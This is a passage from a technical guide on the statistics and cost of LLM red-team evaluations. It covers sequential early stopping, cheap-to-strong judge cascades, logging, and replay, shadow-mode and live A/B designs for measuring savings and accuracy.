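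For an SPRT, an evaluator can use the least favourable judge error rates that are compatible with the labels. With 1,000 labelled non-breaches, 300 labelled breaches and the same measured accuracy, a true breach rate of 5% could appear as high as 10.8%, and a true rate of 20% could appear as low as 20.2%. Testing 10.8% against 20.2% takes about 84 trials on average at the acceptable rate, compared with 46 if the judge's error rates were known exactly. The chance that the judge's real error rates lie outside the assumed range adds at most 5 percentage points to each error limit. With only 100 labels of each kind, the two rates become 15.5% and 17.8%, and the average rises to about 1,400 trials. Labelling more responses is then likely to be cheaper than running more trials.

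## Running early stopping and a judge cascade together

An evaluator can use early stopping and a judge cascade in the same run, but the sequential test then uses the cascade's verdicts, including the wrong ones. This affects both the error rates and the saving.

### The combined procedure

The procedure for one attack puts the confidence gate inside the loop of the SPRT:

```
r0 = rate at which the cascade reports breaches if the true rate is p0
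r1 = rate at which the cascade reports breaches if the true rate is p1
score = 0
for trial = 1 to cap:
    response = run the attack once
    verdict, confidence = cheap_judge(response)
    if confidence < threshold:
        verdict = strong_judge(response)
    if verdict is breach:
        score = score + ln(r1 / r0)
    else:
        score = score + ln((1 - r1) / (1 - r0))
    write the trial to the log
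    if score >= upper boundary:  return FAIL
    if score <= lower boundary:  return PASS
return UNDECIDED
```

The boundaries are the same as before, but r0 and r1 replace the true breach rates, as with any imperfect judge.

The example throughout this section is a made-up cascade that escalates 35% of responses to a strong judge that is always right. It accepts the cheap judge's verdicts on the rest, including some confident mistakes. As a result, the cascade misses 10% of all breaches and flags 2.5% of all harmless responses. A true breach rate of 5% then appears as 6.9%. A true rate of 20% still appears as 20%, because the missed breaches and false flags cancel out at that rate.

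The adjusted test therefore compares 6.9% with 20%. With 5% error limits, it needs 20 clean trials in a row to pass an attack, compared with 18 for the original test. Three breaches fail an attack only if they come within the first four trials, instead of the first ten.

### What to log

An auditor should be able to recompute every stop from the log. Before the first trial, the evaluator records the two breach rates, the error limits, the cap, the gate's threshold, the versions and prompts of all the models, and the random seed. For each trial, the log needs:

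- the attack, the trial's place in the planned order, and the full response;
- the cheap judge's verdict and confidence, and the strong judge's verdict if there was one;
- the score after the trial;
- the tokens and cost of every model call, including failed and repeated ones.

For each stop, the log also needs the boundary reached and the results of any trials still running at that moment.

Standard tools record only part of this. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to the institute's Inspect software, describes one hook that runs before each trial and can skip it, and another that receives the scores afterwards. Inspect logs which trials it skipped, but the reason and further details are optional, so the evaluator has to supply the score and the boundary. *CART* (2026), a framework for adaptive red teaming, has its judge record confidence, severity and evidence for every probe.

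The full response is the most important thing to store, because the evaluator can judge it again without new calls to the target if the judge turns out to be faulty.

### Why the savings don't multiply

Suppose target calls make up 70% of an evaluation's cost and judging makes up 30%. Early stopping halves the number of trials, and a cascade cuts the cost of judging each one by 60%. The remaining cost is

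0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.41

Early stopping and the judge cascade together save 59% of the cost. If judging were the whole cost, the two reductions would multiply, leaving 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the cost and saving 80%. But the cascade doesn't make target calls cheaper, so the saving would be only 65% even if the judge were free.

Early stopping alone would save 50% and the cascade alone 18%, but together they save 59% rather than the sum of 68%, because early stopping has already removed half of the judging.

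This arithmetic assumes that the escalation rate stays the same when runs stop early, but it may change. In the earlier suite, 160 attacks never succeed and 40 succeed half the time. The strong attacks supply 20% of the trials in a fixed-n run but only about 8% with early stopping, because their runs end quickly. If the cascade escalates 20% of responses to the weak attacks and 60% of responses to the strong ones, its overall escalation rate falls from 28% to 23%. The rate could rise instead in a suite with many borderline attacks, since those attacks run longest and may produce the most ambiguous responses. An evaluator should therefore estimate the escalation rate from the trials that a stopped run would contain.

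### How the cascade affects the test

A cascade's error rates depend on the responses it judges. Suppose it falsely flags 0.5% of plain refusals but 10% of long answers that leave out the harmful part. If an attack has a 5% breach rate and all its other responses are refusals, the cascade flags about 5% of responses. If the other responses are all long answers of this kind, it flags 14%, and the adjusted test fails the attack more often than not. When attacks produce such different responses, the evaluator needs separate values of r0 and r1 for each group of attacks.

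Changing the gate's threshold during a run changes what the test measures. If a looser threshold doubles the example cascade's false flags to 5%, the reported rate for an attack with a true breach rate of 5% rises from 6.9% to 9.25%, although the target hasn't changed. Replacing either judge has the same kind of effect. *Who Drifted* (2026), which is about distinguishing changes in a system from changes in its judge, notes that the usual corrections assume the judge's errors stay constant. An evaluator who has to change the threshold should apply the new one to all the stored responses and recalculate each score from the first trial. If the early results prompted the change, the original error limits no longer hold, and the evaluator needs new trials.

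Sending a verdict to the strong judge whenever it would end the test with a fail only partly corrects the errors that the cascade adds. With the example cascade and the original 5% and 20% test, exact calculation shows that 10.4% of attacks with a 5% breach rate fail. Checking the final verdict lowers this to 7.8%, compared with 3.2% for a perfect judge. The rate remains higher because two false flags followed by one real breach still fail the attack.

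It works better to have the strong judge check all the earlier "breach" verdicts too. The evaluator reverses any that the strong judge rejects, recalculates the score, and fails the attack only if the score is still above the boundary. Wald's limit on false alarms then holds if the strong judge is right, because a fail requires enough real breaches to reach the boundary. This usually takes only a few extra calls per attack. The check doesn't find breaches that the cheap judge missed, and removing false flags makes a pass slightly more likely, so the evaluator still has to simulate the rate of missed breaches.

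Random checks can correct both kinds of error. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, send some of a language model's labels to human annotators. The probability of a check can depend on the model's output and on all earlier results, but it must be set before anyone sees the human label and must never fall below a fixed minimum. The correction resembles the one in *CELEUS*. In its simplest form, each response counts as

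cheap verdict + (checked verdict − cheap verdict) / probability of a check

with the second term left out if there was no check. If the cheap judge reports a breach, the probability of a check is 25%, and the check finds no breach, the response counts as 1 − 1/0.25 = −3.

An SPRT for yes-or-no results can't use a value of −3, so the evaluator needs a confidence sequence instead. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, Gao and colleagues needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. If a strong judge replaces the annotators, the interval estimates the breach rate according to that judge.

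A fully joint rule would decide after every call whether to get another judgment or run another trial. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) solves a related problem, in which the evaluator queries two language models in sequence and can switch between them as evidence accumulates. Its optimality guarantee is asymptotic, so it may not apply to a test that can end after 18 trials.

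### Trials already running

Evaluators run trials in parallel to save time, but they pay for every trial they start. If an attack would pass at trial 18 and the software runs batches of 16, the evaluator pays for 32 trials. For 200 attacks that never succeed, that is 6,400 trials instead of 3,600. The saving over a fixed-n run of 10,000 trials drops from 64% to 36%.

The overshoot can be small in a long run. In one of Pilditch's tests of optstop, the rule would have stopped a full run at trial 247, and a live run ended at trial 259. Pilditch attributes the difference to trials still in progress. Infrequent checks also cause overshoot. In another test, the target was an interval 20 points wide, but optstop stopped only after it had narrowed to 16.3 points.

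The simplest remedy is to run different attacks in parallel, with only one trial of each at a time. This avoids overshoot and can keep 16 workers busy until fewer than 16 attacks remain.

If several trials of the same attack run together, the evaluator must add their results to the score in the planned order. Refusals are usually short and finish first, while a long harmful answer takes more time and may then wait for the strong judge. In an extreme case, 32 trials of an attack with a 20% breach rate start together and all the clean ones finish before any breach. If the evaluator scored results as they arrived, the first 18 would all be clean more than 99.9% of the time, and the attack would pass the test.

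The evaluator also needs a rule for late results. Suppose the first three trials in a batch of 16 are breaches and the other 13 are clean. The original test fails the attack at trial 3, but by trial 16 its score has dropped from 4.16 to 1.92, back between the boundaries. Checking after every trial and checking only at the end of each batch are both valid, as long as the evaluator chooses between them before seeing the results.

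### When the check costs more than it saves

Counts of trials or rounds don't include the computation used to decide when to stop. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which one language model answers a question, a second criticises the answer, and the first revises it, for up to six rounds. Shrivastava generated all six rounds once for each of 60 test questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts. The models and the judge were all versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

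| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule, with a judge scoring every draft | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the drafts stop changing, no judge | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always stop after three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always stop after one round | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |

The full rule removed 60% of the rounds but more than doubled the number of tokens. These figures imply that judging one draft took roughly 9,000 tokens, while an average round of writing and criticism took about 1,800. Even if the full rule had always stopped after the first draft, it would have saved very few tokens.

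The rule without a judge compares each draft with the previous one, using numerical representations that a small local model computes. It saved 38% with no detectable loss of quality, but the data could not rule out a loss larger than 0.02, the limit Shrivastava used. A preset limit of one or three rounds saved more than either adaptive rule.

In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) found that the same early-stopping check can help on one task and hurt on another. Three language models debate a question. After each round, a fourth call scores their agreement, and an SPRT on the scores decides whether to stop. A five-round debate takes 15 calls without the check. With the check, each round takes four calls, so it saves calls only if debates end in fewer than 3.75 rounds on average.

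On arithmetic problems, debates with the check ended after an average of 1.01 rounds and used 4.06 calls. On multiple-choice questions, 99.5% of debates ran to the cap of eight rounds and used about 32 calls, because the models agreed just as firmly on wrong answers as on right ones. Morandi's calibration on 40 other questions had already shown that the score carried almost no information on this task. A single vote without debate used three calls and was about as accurate on both tasks.

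In red teaming, a fixed-n run usually judges every response, so an SPRT that uses the same verdicts adds only a simple calculation. It costs more when the evaluator would otherwise have judged only a sample, or when stopping requires immediate verdicts and the provider charges less for delayed ones. Extra calls to decide where to send a response also add to the cost. Zhu and colleagues include these calls in the cost of their judge panels, and *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* counts the scheduler's cost as well as the attacks'.

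### Four policies compared

A simple numerical model shows how the two methods interact. The suite has 200 attacks, 160 with a breach rate of 5% and 40 with a breach rate of 20%, and all trials are independent. A target run costs 7 cents, a strong judgment 3 cents and a cheap judgment 0.15 cents, so target runs make up 70% of the cost without a cascade. The model uses the cascade from the earlier example, which cuts judging costs by 60%.

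Fixed-n runs use 50 trials per attack, and six or more breaches count as a fail. Early stopping uses the SPRT to test a breach rate of 5% against one of 20%, with 5% error limits and no cap on the number of trials. The last two rows adjust both tests to the rates the cascade reports. With this adjustment, the fixed-n run needs 69 trials per attack, and nine or more breaches count as a fail.

The figures below are expected values from an exact calculation. Simulating 50,000 runs per breach rate, the number Morandi used, would check each error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

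| Policy | Trials | Cheap judge calls | Strong judge calls | False alarms (of 160) | Missed breaches (of 40) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 6.0 | 1.9 | $1,000 |
| Early stopping alone | 5,790 | 0 | 5,790 | 5.2 | 1.8 | $579 |
| Cascade alone, original test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,500 | 20.3 | 1.9 | $820 |
| Both, original test | 6,840 | 6,840 | 2,390 | 16.6 | 1.8 | $561 |
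| Cascade alone, adjusted test | 13,800 | 13,800 | 4,830 | 7.4 | 2.0 | $1,132 |
| Both, adjusted test | 7,970 | 7,970 | 2,790 | 5.2 | 1.9 | $654 |

Using both methods with the original test is the cheapest policy, but it produces about three times as many false alarms as early stopping alone. The cascade's false flags also make acceptable attacks look closer to borderline, so the test takes 18% more trials. The number of missed breaches hardly changes because this cascade reports a 20% breach rate correctly, but a cascade with fewer false flags would miss more breaches.

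Adjusting the test brings the false alarms back down but takes more trials. At these prices, the extra target calls cost more than the cascade saves. Adding the cascade to early stopping raises the cost from $579 to $654, and adding it to a fixed-n run also raises the cost.

With the adjusted test, adding this cascade to early stopping saves money only if a target run costs less than about 1.2 times as much as a strong judgment. For example, if a target run costs 2 cents, a strong judgment 10 cents and a cheap one 0.5 cents, early stopping alone costs $695 and both methods together cost $478.

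## Measuring the savings by replay, shadow mode and live A/B test

The costs in the last table, such as $579 for early stopping alone and $654 for both methods, depend on assumed prices and breach rates. An evaluator can measure the saving on a real suite in three ways. Replay applies a stopping or routing rule to a completed run. Shadow mode runs every planned trial while recording where the rule would have stopped. A live A/B test randomly assigns attacks to a full run or a reduced run and compares the actual costs and results of the two runs.

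| | Replay | Shadow mode | Live A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trials needed | None | The full number for every attack | The full number in one arm, fewer in the other |
| How it compares verdicts | Both rules on the same trials | Both rules on the same trials | Each rule on different attacks |
| Cost of the reduced run | Calculated | Calculated | Observed |
| Main weakness | Assumes that stopping changes nothing else | Saves nothing while it runs | Needs thousands of attacks to compare accuracy |

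### When replay is exact

If the prompts are stored and the trials are independent, replay gives the same verdict that the SPRT would have reached. A stop at trial 18 depends only on the first 18 results, which would have been the same even if the other 32 trials had not been run.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, describe when replaying a method that cuts a model's reasoning short gives the same stopping decisions as a live run. The decisions match if the text so far, the sampling settings and the output of the stopping check are identical, and the method doesn't change the reasoning before stopping it. A second live run can still differ because the model samples its text at random.

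An evaluator can test dozens of rules on one complete run. To replay a cascade, the evaluator runs the cheap judge on the stored responses and looks up the strong judge's verdict wherever the gate would have escalated, without calling the target again. Replaying the trials in shuffled order shows how much the result depends on their order. Pilditch did this for optstop, the Bayesian stopping package described earlier, and the interval at the stopping point contained the full run's result in all 90 comparisons.

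If each attack has 50 recorded trials, replay can test only stopping rules with a cap of 50 or less, because the evaluator doesn't know how attacks still undecided after 50 trials would have ended.

Replay also fails when stopping early would have changed later trials. Suppose an attacker model carries what it learns from one attack to the next. In the recorded run, it made 50 attempts at the first attack before starting the second. If the reduced run stops the first attack at trial 18, the attacker starts the second with less experience, and the recorded trials don't show what it would have done.

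A similar problem arises when people use a chatbot. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives a constructed example of two models that help users write e-mails. The new model is as good as the old one on routine requests and better on difficult ones, so it does better when both receive the same requests. But the quality of its answers encourages users to attempt difficult e-mails, and in a live test its success rate would be 81%, compared with 87% for the old model. A larger sample would not make the two tests agree, because users send the new model different requests in the live test.

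In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) used replay to choose the settings for a live experiment. They trained a customer-service agent by reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each task. During each attempt, a second model predicted whether the attempt would succeed. Once the prediction was confident enough, the software stopped the attempt and used the predicted outcome as the reward.

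Replaying this rule on completed training runs showed that it saved more when the predictor had examples of each task from the start. At 84% prediction accuracy, the rule would have saved 47.5% of the computation with those examples, compared with 24.5% when the predictor had to collect them during training. Live runs gave the same ordering, with savings of 63.0% and 35.5% at a confidence threshold of 0.7 and no attempts exempt from stopping. The replayed and live savings aren't directly comparable, because the replayed pair is matched on accuracy and the live pair on the threshold.

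Replay couldn't show how well the trained agent would perform, because each predicted reward changes the agent that makes the next attempts. In the live setting that saved 47.3% of the computation, the agent solved 31.9% of the test tasks, compared with 35.0% after full training. Gill and colleagues note that this is within one standard deviation of the full-training result. But they ran each setting only three times, so the 3.1-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, and a loss of eight points would also fit the data.

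### Why replayed savings are often too high

A simple replay estimates savings by multiplying the number of avoided trials by an average price. This leaves out the cost of trials already running when the rule ended the evaluation, failed calls that the software repeated, and the stopping check itself. Nguyen and colleagues count the tokens that the check generates, but they assume that saving and reloading the model's intermediate state adds no overhead, and they don't measure running time.

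Discounts for repeated text also shrink the saving. Suppose that reading an attack's long prompt costs 10 cents the first time and 1 cent on each later trial, because the provider caches it. Reading the prompt then costs 59 cents over 50 trials and 27 cents over 18. Stopping at trial 18 avoids 64% of the trials but only 54% of this cost.

Choosing the rule and measuring its performance on the same data also introduces error. If an evaluator replays 50 thresholds and reports the best one, part of that threshold's advantage is probably luck. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the threshold on some of the attacks and test it on the others. All the trials of an attack should go to the same side of the split, since otherwise the threshold is tested on attacks that were used to choose it.

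Even with separate data, a small tuning set can mislead. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) trained a small judge to decide when Search-R1, a question-answering system, had searched enough. A decision to stop counted as right if the system could already give the correct answer, and Luo required at least 90% of these decisions to be right. On the 100 questions used to choose the threshold, 10 of the judge's 11 decisions to stop were right, but on 800 new questions only 62% were. Ten out of 11 is compatible with a true rate as low as 59%, so the first 100 questions did not show that the judge was 90% reliable.

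### What shadow mode adds

In shadow mode, the software applies the stopping rule as results arrive but continues the trials after the rule would have stopped them. For a cascade, the strong judge labels every response, and the gate records which ones it would have escalated. The evaluator therefore gets two verdicts on every attack from the same trials, one with the stopping rule or cascade and one without it.

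Comparing the score at the stopping point with the full score from the same run removes most of the random variation. Pilditch used shadow mode for the nine validation settings described earlier, in which optstop would have saved 81% of the trials on average. Because both scores came from the same run, the gap between them measured only the effect of leaving out the later trials.

Shadow mode can also expose software faults that replay would miss, such as results that arrive in the wrong order. It can't show the final cost under early stopping, because no trial is stopped early.

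The full run can also give the wrong verdict, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a verdict is right. In the 5% and 20% example, the 50-trial test is wrong on about 4% of attacks that succeed at the acceptable rate and about 5% of those that succeed at the unacceptable rate. When the two verdicts differ, the evaluator can run more trials of that attack to find out which is wrong.

### Designing a live test

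Only a live test can show what the reduced run actually costs. It works as follows:

1. Before the first trial, write down the margin, the number of attacks, the outcomes to compare and the analysis.
2. Randomly assign each attack to the full run or the reduced run.
3. Run both arms over the same period, with attacks from the two arms mixed together and with the same pinned versions of the target, the attacker and the judges.
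4. Record the tokens, money and time for every call, including failed and repeated ones.
5. Have one reference judge label a sample of responses from both arms without knowing which arm each came from.
6. Compare the arms as assigned, keeping attacks whose runs crashed or timed out.

The evaluator has to randomise whole attacks because a stopping rule acts on an attack's entire sequence of trials. Stored prompts don't influence one another, so the evaluator can divide the attacks from each template evenly between the arms, which makes the arms more alike. If an attacker model applies what it learns from one attack to another, those attacks have to stay in the same arm. The attacker also needs a separate memory for each arm so that lessons from the full run can't improve the attacks in the reduced run.

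If the arms run one after the other, a change in the target, the price or the provider's speed could be mistaken for an effect of the rule. Pinning the model versions prevents some of these changes, and interleaving the attacks from the two arms spreads the rest across both.

The reference judge has to be independent of both arms. If the full run's strong judge also served as the standard, its mistakes would count as correct, and the cascade would be marked wrong wherever the cheap judge was right and the strong judge was wrong. As in any run that stops early, the labelled sample should come from trials that run regardless of the stopping rule.

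Early stopping can save money but make a run take longer. Suppose each trial takes one minute and the evaluator can run 1,000 trials at once. A fixed-n run of 10,000 trials takes about ten minutes. With early stopping and each attack's trials run one at a time, the run takes at least 18 minutes if any attack passes, because the 5% and 20% test needs at least 18 trials to pass an attack.

In a test with only two arms, an evaluator can also fail to notice that one of the combined methods raises the cost. In the last section's example, early stopping with an adjusted cascade cost 35% less than the full run, but early stopping alone cost 42% less. Comparing only the full run with the combination would make the cascade look worthwhile. Using four arms avoids this problem: neither method, early stopping alone, the cascade alone, and both. If the budget allows only one extra arm, early stopping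 alone is the most useful to add.

### Checking the test with two identical arms

In an A/A check, both arms get the full run, so any difference in cost or results that isn't due to chance must come from a fault in the randomisation, the software or the analysis.

One A/A check with new trials can find a large fault, such as a log that leaves out repeated calls in one arm. The evaluator can test the analysis more thoroughly, without new calls, by splitting the attacks of a stored full run into two random halves and comparing them, 1,000 times over. At a significance level of 5%, about 50 comparisons should show a significant difference.

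If the analysis finds significant differences in far more than 5% of comparisons where no real difference exists, it is usually treating related results as independent. With 50 trials per attack and a correlation of 0.1 between trials of the same attack, ignoring the correlation raises the rate to about 42%. The evaluator can correct this by calculating one result per attack and comparing those.

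### When to stop the live test

Checking a live test repeatedly and stopping when the results seem good enough raises its error rate, just as it does for a single attack. The simplest solution is to fix the number of attacks in advance and analyse the results once.

An evaluator who wants several chances to stop can plan them in advance. With five checks, an error limit of 1% at each keeps the total error from exceeding 5%. However, this approach can take up to 62% more attacks than a single analysis to keep 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of accepting an equally accurate reduced run. Methods designed for repeated checks need fewer extra attacks.

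The evaluator can abandon the reduced run at any time if it looks harmful, because this can't lead to accepting a bad rule. A clear cost saving should not end the test, since it usually appears long before the accuracy result.

*Sequential Probability Ratio Test Using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (Ho and Thomas, 2026) describes a sequential method that the software company Atlassian uses for A/B tests of its products. The method applies Wald's boundaries to the difference between two groups and sets a maximum sample size. If a test is still undecided at that size, it counts as not having shown an effect. The equivalent rule for a test of early stopping is to keep the full run unless the data show that the loss is acceptable.

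Across 46 Atlassian experiments, the median saving was 45.5% of the sample a fixed plan would have required. Ten experiments used more than the fixed plan, and the worst used 3.4 times the planned sample. If all the plans had been the same size, that one overrun would cancel the savings from five experiments at the median. An evaluator should therefore report the total sample used across all attacks as well as the median saving per attack.

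Ho and Thomas calculated the fixed plans from each experiment's data and didn't run them as a second arm. The teams had also chosen the sequential method themselves, so the experiments may not be typical of the company's tests. The true effects of the product changes are unknown, so the 46 experiments can't show how many decisions were wrong. In the main simulations, where the effects were known, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. In one of these simulations, with a small effect and few checks, the method used about 3% more data than the fixed plan.

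### Showing that accuracy hasn't fallen

A small test can easily miss a large difference between the arms, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that they are equally accurate. A non-inferiority test assumes instead that the reduced run is less accurate by at least a set margin, and the run passes only if the data rule this out. If the margin is two points, the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the loss in accuracy has to be below two points.

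The result can depend on the margin. Pilditch's shadow runs on mathematics and science questions were undecided with a margin of two points, but both passed with a margin of five points, equal to optstop's precision threshold. An evaluator who sets the margin after seeing the data can therefore often get the desired answer.

Luo compared the full search with early stopping on the same 800 questions, having decided in advance to accept an accuracy loss of up to two percentage points. Early stopping lowered accuracy by 0.625 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.25 points to no change, which is within that margin. It made 77 fewer searches out of 2,081 (3.7%), but Luo didn't count the judge's computation.

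A rule that rarely stops early can pass a test of average accuracy even if many of its stops are bad. Here the judge stopped early on only 69 of the 800 questions, and 27 of those stops were unsafe, meaning that the system could not yet give the correct answer. Most of the unsafe stops did no damage, because the full search also ended with a wrong answer or the final answer was correct anyway. Compared with the full search, stopping early made six answers wrong and one right. The net loss of five answers is 0.6% of all the questions but 7% of the 69 that were stopped early.

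The overall breach rate can hide errors in the reduced run. If 10% of attacks cause a breach in the full run, a margin of two percentage points would allow the reduced run to miss a fifth of those breaches. False alarms can also offset missed breaches, so the rate stays the same even though the two runs flag different attacks. The evaluator therefore needs a separate margin for missed breaches. To show with 95% confidence that the reduced run misses fewer than 10% of the breaches found by the full run, a shadow run needs at least 29 such breaches with no misses. At a 10% breach rate, that takes about 290 attacks.

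### How many attacks the test needs

For two independent arms, the usual normal approximation for the number of attacks in each arm is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the share of attacks that fail, m is the margin, and the two constants correspond to a one-sided error limit of 5% and 80% power. The formula assumes that the reduced run is in fact as accurate as the full run. If 10% of attacks fail and the margin is two points, each arm needs about 2,800 attacks.

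A shadow run needs far fewer, because attacks that get the same verdict from both rules add no variation to the difference. If D is the share of attacks on which the verdicts differ, the number needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × D / m²

With 2% disagreement and a two-point margin, this gives about 310 attacks.

In a live test, the evaluator can also use pairs, running every attack once in full and once with the reduced method, in random order. The verdicts differ more often than in shadow mode because the two runs use different trials. In the earlier suite with 160 attacks at a 5% breach rate and 40 at 20%, about 7% of the verdicts would differ between a fixed-n run and a separate SPRT run.

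| Design | Assumption | Attacks for a 2-point margin | Attacks for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test, different attacks in each arm | 10% of attacks fail | 2,800 per arm | 11,100 per arm |
| Live test, every attack run twice | 7% of verdicts differ | 1,100 | 4,300 |
| Shadow run | 2% of verdicts differ | 310 | 1,200 |

At least 310 attacks are needed. With so few, only about six verdicts differ, and the normal approximation is poor. If the reduced run really loses two points, and every difference is a loss, it passes about 13% of the time instead of 5%. A stricter test that calculates the variation assuming a two-point loss lowers this to about 5%. But with 310 attacks, that test has only about a 70% chance of accepting a reduced run that is equally accurate, so the evaluator should plan for more.

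A cost saving is much easier to show. Suppose the reduced run costs 35% less, and the cost per attack in each arm has a standard deviation equal to its average. With the same error limit and power, about 70 attacks per arm are enough to show a saving. If the saving is only 20%, the test needs about 250 per arm.

A live test can cost more than the method saves over many runs of the suite. At the last section's prices, a full run costs $5 per attack and a run with both methods costs about $3.27. A live test with 2,800 attacks in each arm would cost about $23,000, while a shadow run of 310 attacks would cost about $1,550. Using both methods saves only $346 per run of the 200-attack suite.

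An evaluator can spread a live test over ordinary evaluations, but collecting 5,600 attacks would take 28 runs of that 200-attack suite. The target may change between runs, so the evaluator should re-randomise the attacks for each run and compare the arms within it. Repeating the same attacks also gives less information than testing 5,600 different ones. For most suites, it makes sense to measure accuracy in shadow mode and use a smaller live test to measure the cost.

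### A live test of a judge cascade

No study in this section randomly assigned red-team attacks to either a full run or a run with both early stopping and a judge cascade. In the closest live test of a cascade, Li and colleagues ran Jev with GPT-6 as the strong judge on pairs of answers to questions with objectively correct solutions. They fixed the protocol before calling any model. For each of two sets of questions, they used 100 labelled pairs to choose a threshold with the lower-bound rule described earlier, then tested it on other pairs.

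| | PPE (400 pairs) | JudgeBench, new pairs (170) | Both (570) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Jev alone | 78.2% | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy of the cascade | 88.2% | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy of GPT-6 alone | 88.2% | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| Pairs escalated | 67.8% | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| Saving on GPT-6's fee | 31% | 9% | 25% |
| Median time, cascade | 1.76 s | 2.41 s | 1.87 s |
| Median time, GPT-6 alone | 1.82 s | 2.35 s | 1.91 s |

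The cascade and GPT-6 had the same accuracy, and the 95% interval for the difference was ±0.7 points, well within a two-point margin. The test used paired verdicts, as in shadow mode, instead of randomly assigned arms. GPT-6 judged every pair once, and the cascade reused that verdict whenever it escalated. The two could therefore differ only on the 147 pairs where the gate accepted Jev's verdict, which is why 570 pairs were enough for such a narrow interval.

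The cascade cut the fee by a quarter but the median time by only 2%, because most pairs still had to wait for GPT-6. Li and colleagues calculated the fees from recorded token use and list prices, and describe them as estimates, not invoiced amounts.

They also applied the looser threshold of 0.9 from their earlier test to the same outputs. It would have saved 38% of the fee with an accuracy loss of 0.5 points. The 95% interval, from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.35, is also within a two-point margin. The stricter thresholds therefore saved about 14 percentage points less of the fee, and the accuracy loss they avoided was too small for the test to distinguish from zero.

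In the earlier test on stored verdicts, the cascade had saved 59% of GPT-6's fee. The live saving was much smaller, mainly because the new questions were harder for Jev, which escalated 74% of the pairs instead of 31%. An evaluator who adds harder attacks to a suite should expect a similar drop and remeasure the escalation rate before relying on an old estimate of the saving.
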